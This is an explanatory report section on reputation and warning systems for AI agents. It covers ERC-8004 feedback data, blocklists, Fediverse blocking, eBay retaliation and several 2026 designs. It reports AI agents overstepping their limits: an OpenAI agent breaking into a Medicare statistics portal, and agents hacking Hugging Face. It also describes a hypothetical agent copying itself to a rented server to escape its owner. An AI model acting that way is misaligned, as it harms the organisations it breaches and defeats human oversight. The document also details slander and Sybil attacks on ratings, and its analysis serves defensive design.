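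In the live version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operators can rate the agent. Earlier drafts required the agent's authorisation. In the August 2025 draft, an agent gave a customer this authorisation by accepting their task. Another draft required a signed authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100, while the live version allows values far outside that range. Requiring authorisation would have made it harder for strangers to slander an agent, but a dishonest agent could also have avoided complaints by not authorising the customers it planned to cheat.

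### What three blockchains recorded

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains from the standard's launch until 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
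| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records without evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Records from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of a record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents were placeholders. Only 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

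A record counted as having evidence if its linked file named a payment or a specific task. Reviewers might have dealt with an agent without attaching evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also checked the reviewers' payment histories on Base. Only 6.2 per cent of them had ever made the kind of payment used by x402, a protocol for small automatic payments. Even those reviewers might have paid a different agent from the one they rated. However, the check would have missed customers that paid another way or used a free service.

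Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing who had first sent money to each reviewer's account and grouping accounts with the same source. On BNB Smart Chain, one source had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of all the feedback on that blockchain. A separate analysis of behaviour on Base found an operator that had funded 80 accounts. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts never acted again. The ban on rating one's own agent does little against this, since an owner can fund a new account and rate the agent from there.

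A shared source of money doesn't prove collusion, however, because the same exchange or agent platform could be the first to fund many unrelated customers. This makes the 770 records on Base with a proof of payment hard to interpret. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6 per cent of them, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared proof doesn't indicate genuine feedback, because the registry doesn't verify it. But they also matched the payment codes in 669 records to real transactions, almost all through one platform's escrow account. At least roughly 600 of the flagged records must therefore cite a payment that took place. Colluders may have paid one another or copied other people's codes, or the method may have flagged some of the platform's real customers.

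Discarding all flagged feedback on Base would mean distrusting about 2,800 reviewers and would leave 24,822 agents with no feedback, which resembles an exclusion cascade. If the flags are right, most of those agents' standing was fake, but if some are wrong, honest agents would lose reviews from real customers.

### Few visible complaints, and cheap slander

The registry accepts negative numbers, but reviewers rarely use them. Xiong and colleagues found none on BNB Smart Chain and few if any on Ethereum. For Base, they give a count of 20 in one place and 1 in another, though even 20 would be less than 0.02 per cent of the records.

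Complaints can also be recorded as low positive scores, but these can't be counted reliably because reviewers use different scales, so the share of feedback that is negative is unknown. Under the tag "reachable", a value of 1 usually means the service responded. Under "review", some reviewers seem to use a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100, so a 4 could be high praise or a harsh complaint. All 2,946 values under "trade" on Base are 0, apparently meaning "false".

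Averaging ratings that use different scales can make a positive report count against an agent. Suppose D has a single rating of 100, and another customer then reports a 1 to confirm that its service is reachable. Anyone who averages across all tags would see D's score fall to 50.5.

Deliberate slander is just as easy. If an agent has n records with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to any target t with one more record, whose value must be

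v = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9. A single value of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero, and the registry accepts values down to −10³⁸. Submitting that value would cost about a quarter of a cent at the median price on Base.

Limiting values to between 0 and 100 would protect popular agents more than newcomers. An attacker would need 171 ratings of zero to push the same agent's average below 90, though these would still cost only about 46 cents in total on Base. An agent with four ratings of 95 would drop to 76 after a single zero, and the average rated agent on Base had about four records.

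Xiong and colleagues demonstrate that slander is possible but don't report a targeted case. The score changes they measured are consistent with slander, however. For agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, they recalculated the average scores using only the unflagged records. The median change was -11.0 points on Ethereum, +9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and +0.2 on Base. Coordinated reviewers had therefore usually raised scores on Ethereum and lowered them on BNB Smart Chain.

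Mass-produced ratings may explain the lower scores better than malice. The largest group on BNB Smart Chain gave a value of 70 in 73 per cent of its records, which would pull down the average of any agent that other reviewers rated in the nineties. The largest drop was among 13 Ethereum agents that had valid registration files but listed no services. Flagged feedback had lowered their average scores by a median of 33.5 points. The cause could be slander or a mixture of rating scales, and it is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone.

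Attackers may also have had little to gain. The median agent on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received 70 cents in total. The lack of confirmed slander in such a small market is weak evidence about what rivals would do in a larger one. The study also didn't measure whether a lower score reduces an agent's business, and customers may not look at the scores.

**Revocation.** Only the reviewer can revoke a record. Revoking it removes its value from the average, but the record stays public, marked as revoked. This preserves evidence against a false accuser, who could otherwise slander D, wait for D to lose a contract and then erase the complaint. However, D can't remove a false record if the accuser won't revoke it. Anyone, including D, can attach a public reply, but replies don't change the average. On Base, the owners of 8.5 per cent of agents had replied to feedback,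 while almost none had on the other two blockchains.

Complaints about an agent on one blockchain also don't carry over to another. Xiong and colleagues looked at 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found no significant correlation between their scores on the two chains. An agent with a bad record on one could therefore start again on the other, with much the same effect as whitewashing.

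### The Medicare breach

Sometimes an agency harmed by an AI agent doesn't know there is anything to report. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct how the news reached the government.

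| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

An early Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), dated the breach to 18 July, but the documents put it a month earlier. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice.

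Most of the delay came before the warning was sent. Australian agencies hadn't detected the breach, so a reputation system that relied on victims' reports would have had nothing to pass on. OpenAI found the breach only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.

OpenAI added to the delay by emailing its warning to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability five days after the email arrived. Some checking was sensible, since anyone can send a false tip. But a company that reports its own agent has little reason to invent the accusation, so its report could reasonably be checked first.

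This is a single incident that the operator disclosed. Incidents that nobody discovers or reports leave no dates to compare, so this case can't show how long such warnings usually take.

The government has since announced plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It also accepted the official review's recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A deadline that started when a company discovered an incident could have shortened the 29 days OpenAI took to send its email, but not the 54 days before that.

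## What shared blocklists and marketplace ratings have shown

People shared warnings about hostile computers, badly run servers and dishonest traders long before AI agents existed. The records of these warnings cover millions of complaints. They also show what happened to people who had done nothing wrong, which records of AI agents rarely do.

### How an internet address gets on a blocklist

Blocklists collect internet (IP) addresses that someone has linked to spam, password guessing or other attacks, so that mail servers and firewalls elsewhere can refuse their traffic. Some maintainers run decoy machines, called honeypots, and list the addresses that attack them. Others accept reports from users and organisations. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues compared 47 of these lists over almost eight months in 2017 and 2018. They note that a service that merges reports from many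 contributors can lose the details of how each one collected its evidence.

Many receivers act on the lists automatically. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues surveyed 65 network operators for *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020) and found that 85 per cent used blocklists and 59 per cent used them to block traffic directly. On average, the operators used two paid lists and ten public ones.

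Blocklists that cover the same kind of attacker overlap very little. Li and colleagues found that 73 per cent of the addresses on lists of scanners, which probe other machines for weaknesses, appeared on only one list. For password guessing the figure was 88 per cent, and for the other four kinds of threat it was over 97 per cent. Paying for better data doesn't seem to increase the overlap. *A different cup of TI* compared two leading commercial providers on 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track, and found an average overlap of 2.5 to 4.0 per cent.

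The main reason seems to be that each list covers a tiny part of the problem. Li and colleagues compared the nine scanner lists with traffic to a block of 16 million largely unused addresses, where scanning is easy to spot. In three months, 20.7 million addresses scanned that block, and the nine lists together included less than 2 per cent of them. But 85 per cent of the listed addresses showed up as scanners, so most of the warnings were probably right.

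For agents, this means that a clean record on one list is weak evidence of good behaviour. Requiring two lists to agree before acting would also mean ignoring many reports. Operators who blocked only the addresses that appeared on at least two scanner lists would have ignored 73 per cent of the entries.

Some entries were plainly wrong. Twelve of the 47 lists included reserved addresses, which should never appear on the public internet, and 21 included addresses belonging to popular websites such as GitHub and Dropbox. Li and colleagues could count only obvious mistakes like these, because nobody has a complete record of which addresses attacked someone.

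The lists also differ in how long an accusation lasts. One keeps each entry for 90 days and another for 30, and a new sighting extends the period. On a third list, over 99 per cent of entries lasted for the whole study, while on a fourth, over 70 per cent disappeared in less than six days. Li and colleagues found no clear pattern.

### Innocent users of a listed address

How long a blocklist entry should last depends on whether the same person still uses the address. Internet providers often put several customers behind one address or pass an address from one customer to the next. Ramanathan and colleagues looked for shared and reassigned addresses on 151 public blocklists. To find shared addresses, they searched the file-sharing network BitTorrent for different users active behind the same address at once. To find reassigned ones, they used home measurement devices whose addresses changed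 about once a day.

| | All listed addresses | Shared | Reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses found | 2.2 million | 29,700 | 22,700 |
| Blocklists with at least one | 100% | 60% | 53% |
| Average time on a list | 9 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| Removed within two days | 42% | 60% | 77.5% |

A three-day blocklist entry is still too long for an address that is reassigned daily, because it blocks the culprit on the first day and other customers on the next two.

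Ramanathan and colleagues detected only two users behind most of the shared addresses, and fewer than ten behind 98 per cent of them. The most they detected behind any one address was 78. These counts are minimums because they include only people using BitTorrent. The longest entries lasted all 44 days that the researchers watched.

Mobile networks and large organisations can put hundreds or thousands of people behind one address. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026), less than 2 per cent of active addresses carry over 40 per cent of all traffic under IPv4, the older and still common form of internet addressing. Websites can share addresses too, but *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that almost half of the blocklisted addresses it examined hosted a single site, while fewer than 10 per cent hosted more than 100. The harm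 to bystanders is therefore concentrated in a small share of blocklist entries, which a receiver could check for before blocking.

A marketplace that blocks everything from one operator's address also blocks that operator's honest agents. Because an agent's registration under ERC-8004 can be sold, a buyer may inherit complaints about the previous owner.

Ramanathan and colleagues describe one user who had to solve puzzles to reach websites protected by the security company Cloudflare, because someone else using the same IP address was sending spam. Cloudflare advised users in such cases to get a new address. A spammer would do the same to escape the list, a tactic called whitewashing.

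### Blocking whole servers in the Fediverse

The Fediverse is a network of thousands of independently run social media servers that exchange posts. Most use Mastodon, and some use a similar program called Pleroma. An administrator can block another server, which cuts off everyone on it, but can't punish individual users there.

Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion*, treated Mastodon as a signed network, with follows as positive links and blocks as negative ones. Of 5,413 servers, about 932 blocked others during the year to July 2024, and about 4,848 were blocked by at least one server. The sample probably overstates how common blocking is, because it includes only servers that appeared in both the follow and blocking data.

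Negative links fell from about 16 per cent of the total to about 10 per cent in that year, so blocking didn't escalate. One reason may be that a Fediverse block applies only to the server it names. More administrators can block x without also blocking the servers that exchange posts with x. But Arregui-García and colleagues took the follow links from a single snapshot, so their data can't show whether people left the blocked servers.

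Hassan, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web*, estimated how many people on blocked Pleroma servers had done nothing to deserve it. They used software to score the posts of about 1,620 users for toxicity, profanity and sexual content, and 95.8 per cent of the users were not flagged as harmful. That figure is probably too high, because users counted as harmful only if their posts averaged at least 0.8 out of 1 on one of the three measures. Someone who posted nine polite messages and one threat would normally pass. With a limit of 0.5, 86.4 per cent still passed. The study also found that 87 per cent of blocked servers were blocked by fewer than ten Pleroma servers, so most stayed connected to much of the network.

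Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, studied 214 cases in which one server blocked another. They measured the effects on people who had been talking across the two servers by matching each affected account with a similar one that hadn't experienced a block.

| | Change in posts, affected accounts | Change in posts, matched accounts |
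|---|---|---|
| On the blocked server | −21.9% | −9.5% |
| On the blocking server | −10.7% | −11.1% |

The blocked users posted less, but their posts didn't become measurably less toxic. The users of the blocking server posted about as much as they would have anyway, so the burden of blocking fell mainly on the blocked users. A marketplace agent likewise loses little by refusing to deal with D if it can easily hire E instead.

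### How administrators copy each other's blocks

Few administrators have time to investigate thousands of servers, so many start from someone else's list. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, examined five popular shared lists and interviewed twelve people, nearly all of them Mastodon moderators. Some used a tool that applies a shared list and keeps it up to date automatically. One, from a small server, said they had no time to do this by hand. Another refused to let "someone else's moral judgment" decide the fate of an entire community.

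Many shared lists are built from other lists. Tier-0, for example, mostly contains servers that appear on at least 15 of 27 selected blocklists. Each of those entries is informative only if the administrator who added it looked into the case, so the agreement may be weaker than it looks.

Suppose 10 per cent of servers are harmful, and that an administrator who investigates will block 60 per cent of the harmful ones and 10 per cent of the others. After one block, the chance that the target is harmful is 40 per cent. After three independent blocks, it is 96 per cent. If the second and third administrators copied the first, the chance is still 40 per cent, but an observer who only counts blocks cannot distinguish this case from three independent blocks.

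Copying can also make an old accusation harder to reverse. Suppose 15 administrators independently block a server, just enough to put it on Tier-0, and the administrators of three other source lists then import everything on Tier-0. The server now has 18 votes against it. Four of the original 15 administrators would have to change their minds to get it off the list, instead of one.

The maintainer of Tier-0 noticed this problem and set the threshold at 15 instead of 13 or 14. The list's documentation, *fediverse blocklists*, explains that some sources mainly import Tier-0 or another source's list. The higher threshold offsets the copied votes for servers that are already listed. But a harmful server that nobody has listed yet has no copied votes, so it now needs more independent ones.

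It would be better to count each investigation once, however many lists repeat it. Hang and colleagues' method does this for chains of agents, but only if the original witness is identified. Shared blocklists often leave that information out. The Nexus' *Blocklists in the fediverse* calls for a record of who independently decided on each block, and one of the moderators whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to see whether a block "was inherited".

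Copying between lists can be hard to detect afterwards. In Li and colleagues' study, 93 per cent of the addresses on one list of password guessers were also on a larger list. One list could have copied the other, or both could have caught the same attackers. Comparing which list had each address first didn't settle which had happened. Agents can copy accusations even faster than administrators do, and can rephrase them so that no two look alike.

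### Appealing a block

An experienced Fediverse writer told Zhang and colleagues that blocking a server by mistake is "not the end of the world", because people can get in touch and prompt a second look. To make this informal appeal, affected users first have to learn of the block, and they usually get no direct notice, according to Colglazier and colleagues. Of the 1,807 Mastodon servers that Zhang and colleagues checked, 364 published their blocklists and only 169 gave reasons.

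Reversing a block may not undo the damage either. Colglazier and colleagues explain that a Mastodon block deletes the follower links between the two servers, so users have to find one another again after the block is lifted. An agent marketplace would have a similar problem if it restored D's score after D's customers had signed contracts with E.

Administrators seem to withdraw many blocks. Colglazier and colleagues found 7,445 blocks in servers' public records but excluded 1,347 of them because the records didn't last 92 days. Some of those administrators may have changed their minds, though others may just have stopped publishing their lists.

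### Why eBay's buyers kept quiet

Administrators of blocked servers don't usually retaliate. Hassan and colleagues found almost no correlation between how many blocks a Pleroma server received and how many it issued, and the most heavily blocked server blocked no others. On eBay, by contrast, retaliation was common enough to distort the rating system.

Until 2008, buyers and sellers on eBay could give each other negative ratings. Each could see the other's rating as soon as it appeared, so a seller could wait for the buyer to go first and retaliate if the rating was negative. Buyers who cared about their own records therefore had a reason not to report a bad deal.

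Retaliation made aggressive sellers look better than they were. Suppose two sellers each make 200 sales, of which 20 go badly, and every satisfied buyer leaves a positive rating. The first seller never retaliates, so all 20 unhappy buyers leave negative ratings and its record is 90 per cent positive. The second always retaliates, so 15 of its 20 unhappy buyers stay silent and its record is 180 positive ratings out of 185, or 97 per cent.

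Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, studied retaliatory ratings on eBay and tested two remedies in laboratory markets. The first hid the buyer's and seller's ratings until neither could react to the other's. The second let buyers give sellers an additional rating that sellers couldn't answer. Preventing retaliation led to more accurate ratings, more trust and more efficient trade.

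In May 2008, eBay barred sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl found in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (2016) that buyers became more satisfied afterwards, especially with sellers who had been poorly rated before. Sellers didn't leave the site at a higher rate, so the gain seems to have come from sellers treating their customers better. Warnings can improve behaviour without excluding anyone.

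Letting people withdraw complaints can make retaliation worse. In another set of laboratory markets, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels let two traders agree to cancel their negative ratings of each other (*Dispute Resolution or Escalation?*, 2018). This gave traders a reason to give a negative rating whatever the other had done, because they could offer to withdraw it if the other trader withdrew theirs.

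An AI agent whose operator has told it to protect its score will have the same reason to stay silent as eBay's buyers, even if it feels no fear. ERC-8004 makes retaliation possible because it publishes the reviewer's address with each complaint. If C is also a registered agent, D can look C up and give it a bad rating. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents never learned who had reported them, which removed this risk.

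eBay's solution would be harder to apply to agents, because it depends on buyers and sellers having different roles. eBay can protect itself against buyers who don't pay, so it could afford to silence sellers. But C may hire D one week and work for D the next. If only customers could complain, contractors would have no way to warn each other about a customer that refuses to pay for good work. Hiding both ratings until neither side can respond would suit agents better, though D could still refuse to work with C again.

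### What it costs to start again

The three systems also differ in what someone loses by taking a new identity. A home user can sometimes get a new IP address by restarting a router. A Fediverse user can open an account on another server, but *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) points out that Mastodon's documentation contradicts the claim that users can easily take their posts with them. An eBay seller who opens a new account loses every positive rating on the old one.

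An agent that takes a new identity loses its reputation, as an eBay seller would, but it can switch about as easily as a home user can. Its operator can register a new agent with the same model, instructions and memory, losing only the old agent's record. This helps a cheat with a bad record. An honest agent with hundreds of good reviews and one false accusation would lose far more by starting again, so it would find the false accusation harder to escape than the cheat would find a true one.

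A marketplace could close this escape route by attaching complaints to the operator instead of the agent. But if an operator had a thousand agents, all the others could then lose work because one misbehaved, much as a thousand users can be cut off when their Fediverse server is blocked over one of them. Holding operators responsible is still fairer than blocking a server, because an operator can correct or retire the agent that misbehaved, whereas people on a blocked server have no control over their neighbours. This holds only if the operator, and not its customers, controls the agents.

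## Designs for carrying warnings between agents

Even when operators are held responsible, a warning about one agent still has to reach the others. Three designs from 2026 handle this differently. AgentReputation stores each result with the kind of check behind it, Cairn lets agents' ratings fade within days, and AgentValve limits how much money buyers can lose.

### AgentReputation

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a reputation service for markets where agents debug and audit software. Each finished task produces a record with seven fields: the agent, the task, the type of check, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time, and an integrity field for later disputes, reversals and penalties. An expert's attempt to break the work counts as a stronger check than an automated test.

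Each agent has a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92 per cent success, and ten security audits that only automated scanners checked. A newer agent has completed 30 security audits with 85 per cent success, and experts checked them all. The newer agent is the better choice for auditing software that handles $10 million, because debugging results don't count.

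Negative evidence lowers an agent's score on its card for that type of job and leads to stricter checks on later jobs. The agent can also lose money it deposited in advance. Separate cards work well for differences in skill, since agent D may translate well but clean data badly. They work less well for dishonesty. If D invented results in a debugging job, a customer with a security job would want to know, but that customer's decision doesn't take the debugging card into account.

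The record also has no field for who made the report or did the check. Chishti and colleagues want markets to track how reliable each verifier is, which requires knowing who the verifier was. Their framework is conceptual, and they illustrate it with an invented market but report no experiments.

### Cairn

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. A rating s runs from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), and its weight w is at most 1. Cairn keeps a count of good evidence, α, and a count of bad evidence, β. Both start at 1. A rating adds ws to α and w(1 − s) to β, and whatever exceeds 1 in either count halves every three days. The score is

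score = c × α/(α + β) + (1 − c) × ½

where c = n/(n + 3) is the confidence and n = α + β − 2 is the amount of recent evidence.

If C is the first to rate D and gives it a 0 at full weight, D's score falls from 0.5 to 0.458, then recovers to 0.486 three days later. One accusation therefore does little damage, and a mistaken one fades without anyone having to correct it. Cairn also reports the confidence, so an agent can tell an unknown contractor from an average one.

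But the limit applies to each rating, not each accuser, so one party with several accounts could file ten zeros at once and cut D's score to 0.18. Raters also choose the weight of their own ratings, and the accuracy of their earlier reports doesn't affect the score. In simulations, agents that gave everyone zeros caused almost no false alarms while they were a minority, but as they approached half the population, Cairn wrongly flagged nearly all the honest agents.

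Chard and colleagues also tested how exclusion affects the detection of liars. They measured detection with F1, which is 1 if a method catches every liar and flags nobody else. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when agents refused to use anyone with a score below 0.5 or a confidence below 0.2, because excluded agents got no work and so no new ratings. The drop doesn't mean the liars did more harm, since an agent that nobody hires can't cheat anyone. But exclusion also prevents an innocent agent from earning the ratings that could clear it. The filter could exclude newcomers too, since a single perfect rating gave a confidence of only 0.17 in these simulations.

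Fading is a drawback when the accusation is true. Agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad lost most of their work once detected. But as their bad ratings faded, other agents tried them again, and Cairn had to detect them again. A rating loses 99.9 per cent of its weight in 30 days, which suits a service that had a temporary fault better than an agent that committed fraud.

Warnings can also be hard to find. Chard and colleagues searched 933 real ratings of 218 tools and data sources, using task descriptions as queries. The tool an agent had used appeared among the top five results 34 per cent of the time if its ratings were mostly negative, and 72 per cent otherwise. An agent that finds no complaints about D therefore shouldn't conclude that D is safe.

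In a field study, a language model rated 5,000 agents on Moltbook based on three comments by each. The study therefore tested whether a model can judge posts, not whether customers' complaints are true. Chard and colleagues describe no way for a rated agent to contest its rating.

### AgentValve

Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve turns trust into a spending limit. Each link between agents has a capacity in money, and agent A can pay agent D only if the paths from A to D have enough capacity. Suppose A's link to B has a capacity of $100 and B's link to D has $60. If A pays D $20, AgentValve reserves $20 on both links until A gives feedback.

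| A's feedback | Capacity, A to B | Capacity, B to D | New link, A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | $100 | $60 | $20 |
| Neutral, or none by the deadline | $100 | $60 | None |
| Negative | $80 | $40 | None |

A complaint reduces capacity only along the route the payment used, so it doesn't affect another customer's direct link to D. But it also reduces by $20 the amount A can pay any honest agent it reaches only through B.

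At any moment, honest agents can lose no more to a group of cheats than the total capacity of their links into the group. In tests, adding 10,000 Sybil identities inside the group did not change this limit, but the possible loss grew 10,000-fold under a policy based on counting positive reviews.

AgentValve also limits the damage from false complaints. If paths can have at most h links, dishonest buyers can destroy at most h − 1 dollars of capacity between honest agents for every dollar they pay honest agents. With a limit of six links, $100 of purchases could destroy up to $500 of capacity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a refund could make the attack cheaper. Nobody checks whether a complaint is true. Each side can give feedback only once per payment, so A couldn't withdraw a mistaken complaint, and D would have to rebuild the lost capacity through new business.

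AgentValve limits losses at any one moment, but not the total over time. If A discovers a fraud after the feedback deadline, AgentValve has already restored the capacity, and D can cheat again. The limits also block honest trade. In a network built from about six months of Ethereum transactions, with at most six links per path and four paths per payment, 41 per cent of requested payments went through. The path limits caused 15 per cent to fail, and the other 44 per cent failed because the network had too little capacity. In a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, 85 per cent went through. The attackers in these tests followed scripts, so the results don't show how often real agents would file false complaints.

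### A credit record for agents without owners

AgentValve can limit how much others lose to an agent whose owner nobody can find. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026), an opinion piece in *Fortune*, calls for an "AI credit system" to deal with such agents. California had just sued OpenAI because about 700 of its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lopez argues that liability can work in that case because the agents had an owner. Liability would not work against an agent that copied itself to a rented server and controlled its own money, although Lopez says nobody has documented such an agent yet.

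The AI Rights Institute's *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* similarly compares reputation for AI systems to credit ratings for people. Lopez founded the institute and has a stake in the idea. RNWY, a reputation registry that presents itself as a continuation of the institute's work, offers agents a permanent identity tied to a cryptocurrency wallet. These identities can't be transferred, so agents can't buy good records. But the runaway agent in Lopez's example creates a new wallet, and could do the same to escape a bad record. A credit record therefore restrains an agent only if it needs other agents' trust and can't get it under a new name.

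### What an accusation should contain

A useful accusation gives others enough information to check it, limit its effects and withdraw it later. C's complaint about D might look like this:

| Field | C's entry |
|---|---|
| Report number | A code calculated from the report's contents |
| Author | C and its operator, with a digital signature |
| Target | D, its operator, and its model and software version |
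| Proof of the dealing | The job number and payment record |
| Claim | D deleted 1,200 valid customer records |
| Evidence | Digital fingerprints of the files before and after the job |
| Scope | Data cleaning |
| Expiry | Seven days, unless a verifier confirms the claim |

The target of a warning can be hard to specify. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a discussion among internet standards engineers about the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. If D's model caused the errors, other agents with the same model may make them too, but if the cause was something in D's memory, only D is affected. The errors may also have come from a subagent to which D passed the job.

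Warnings have to include proof that the sender dealt with the agent. ERC-8004 makes this proof optional, and almost none of the records that Xiong and colleagues collected include it. Proof other than payment should also be accepted. For example, the Australian agency whose portal an OpenAI agent breached wasn't a customer, but it could have supplied server logs.

Evidence can expose the agents' users. Flanagan warns that linking an agent's activities across services could reveal its user's medical condition or job search. A fingerprint helps because it shows whether a file has changed without revealing its contents. The verifier can see the files, while other agents see only the fingerprints.

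A warning's expiry date should depend on what a verifier has found. A week is long enough for an unchecked complaint. Confirmed fraud should stay on record for longer, which it does not in Cairn.

### How far a warning travels

Any agent thinking of hiring D should be able to see C's report, but the report should lower only D's score. One-step distrust, which follows this rule, gave the most accurate predictions on Epinions. Agents that vouched for D may be worth checking, but C's report contains no evidence against them.

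Agents that pass the report on should attach the signed original. Receivers can then count each report number once, however many agents repeat it, and ignore any retelling without a number. Fediverse administrators can't count reports this way when shared blocklists omit who first investigated a server. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to information in agents' shared memory. Each approval applies to one exact piece of content, and each identity can approve that content only once.

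A marketplace can't tell from the number of reports whether the accusers share an operator or an underlying model. If it knows that they do, it can cap their combined weight, as Zhang and colleagues do in MiniRep.

### Who checks, and who pays

Ye and Steinhardt's EscRepVote reduces the number of checks by ignoring agents whose reports keep failing them. A new agent has no record to judge, so a marketplace could instead ask it for a deposit, which the agent would lose if the verifier rejected its report.

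Suppose the verifier is right 90 per cent of the time and the deposit is $20. An agent that reports a real cheat loses $2 on average, and a liar loses $18. If getting D excluded is worth $100 to a rival, a false complaint brings in 0.1 × $100 = $10 on average, which is less than the $18 the rival loses by lying.

But the marketplace may restrict D during the check. If $50 of D's work goes to the rival in that time, the lie earns $60 on average, far more than the $18 it costs. The deposit would have to be at least $67 to deter it. An agent with a true complaint would then lose about $6.70 on average, and some small customers couldn't afford to complain.

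The choice of verifier also matters. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for a knowledge base that agents maintain together. When an agent disputes an accepted entry, a new panel with none of the original reviewers reviews it. Panel members can't see one another's votes until voting closes. In a simulation with 100 agents, hiding the votes raised precision (the share of accepted entries that were good) by more than 8 percentage points, a larger gain than any other part of the design produced. The simulation didn't test the limits on disputes or the penalties for agents. Under Johnson's rules, only established agents can file an ordinary dispute, so a cheated newcomer would have no way to complain.

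### Caution, limits and exclusion

While a check is under way, other agents can carry on as before, take more care, limit what D may do, or exclude it. PerMIT takes a middle course. One rejection flags an item in the shared memory and stops it from gaining approved status, but doesn't delete it. Agents can still use the item after checking it themselves, and the next eligible agents that need it decide whether it stays. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, no planted instruction gained approved status in communities of up to 90 agents. Unlike a piece of information, however, a contractor loses income when it is flagged.

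Whether a temporary limit is worth its cost depends on the probability p that the accusation is true. Suppose that:

- a dishonest D would cause $1,000 of harm if nobody restricted it;
- a limit on the size of D's jobs cuts the harm during the check to $100, but costs an honest D $50 of work;
- the check costs $20, and is wrong 10 per cent of the time whether D is honest or not;
- excluding D prevents all harm, but costs $600 in total if D is honest.

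With a limit, a dishonest D costs $100 + $20 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $220, where the last term is the chance that the verifier wrongly clears it. An honest D costs $50 + $20 + 0.1 × $600 = $130. The expected costs are therefore:

| Response | Formula | p = 5% | p = 40% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the report | 1,000p | $50 | $400 | $800 |
| Limit D and check | 130 + 90p | $135 | $166 | $202 |
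| Exclude D without a check | 600(1 − p) | $570 | $360 | $120 |

The limit is the cheapest response if p is between 14 and 68 per cent. Below 14 per cent, the marketplace should keep the report on file, because a second report could change the decision. For example, if dishonest agents are six times as likely as honest ones to attract a complaint, an independent second report raises p from 5 to 24 per cent, enough to justify the limit.

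### The case for excluding first

Exclusion is easiest to justify when the harm is severe and irreversible. An agent that is copying patients' records can finish long before a panel meets. Suppose the possible harm is $100,000 instead of $1,000, a limit still lets a tenth of it happen during the check, and the other assumptions stay the same. Excluding D without a check is then the cheapest response whenever p is above about 2.3 per cent, so even a warning from an unreliable accuser would be worth acting on.

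However, p depends on the policy. Suppose a marketplace gets ten reports of severe harm a month and five are true. If it starts excluding agents automatically, rivals have a reason to allege severe harm in every complaint. With 500 reports a month and only five true ones, p falls to 1 per cent. Exclusion then costs $594 per report on average, compared with $329 for a limit and a check. To resist this, the marketplace should judge the possible harm by what D has access to, not by what C alleges.

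A middle option is to suspend D's most dangerous permissions at once, let it continue other work, and check the report quickly. Johnson has a similar rule for urgent reports about illegal content or leaked personal data. Any agent can file one, and if a reviewer finds it credible, the system hides the content before the full review. An accuser loses more reputation for an unfounded urgent report than for an unfounded ordinary one.

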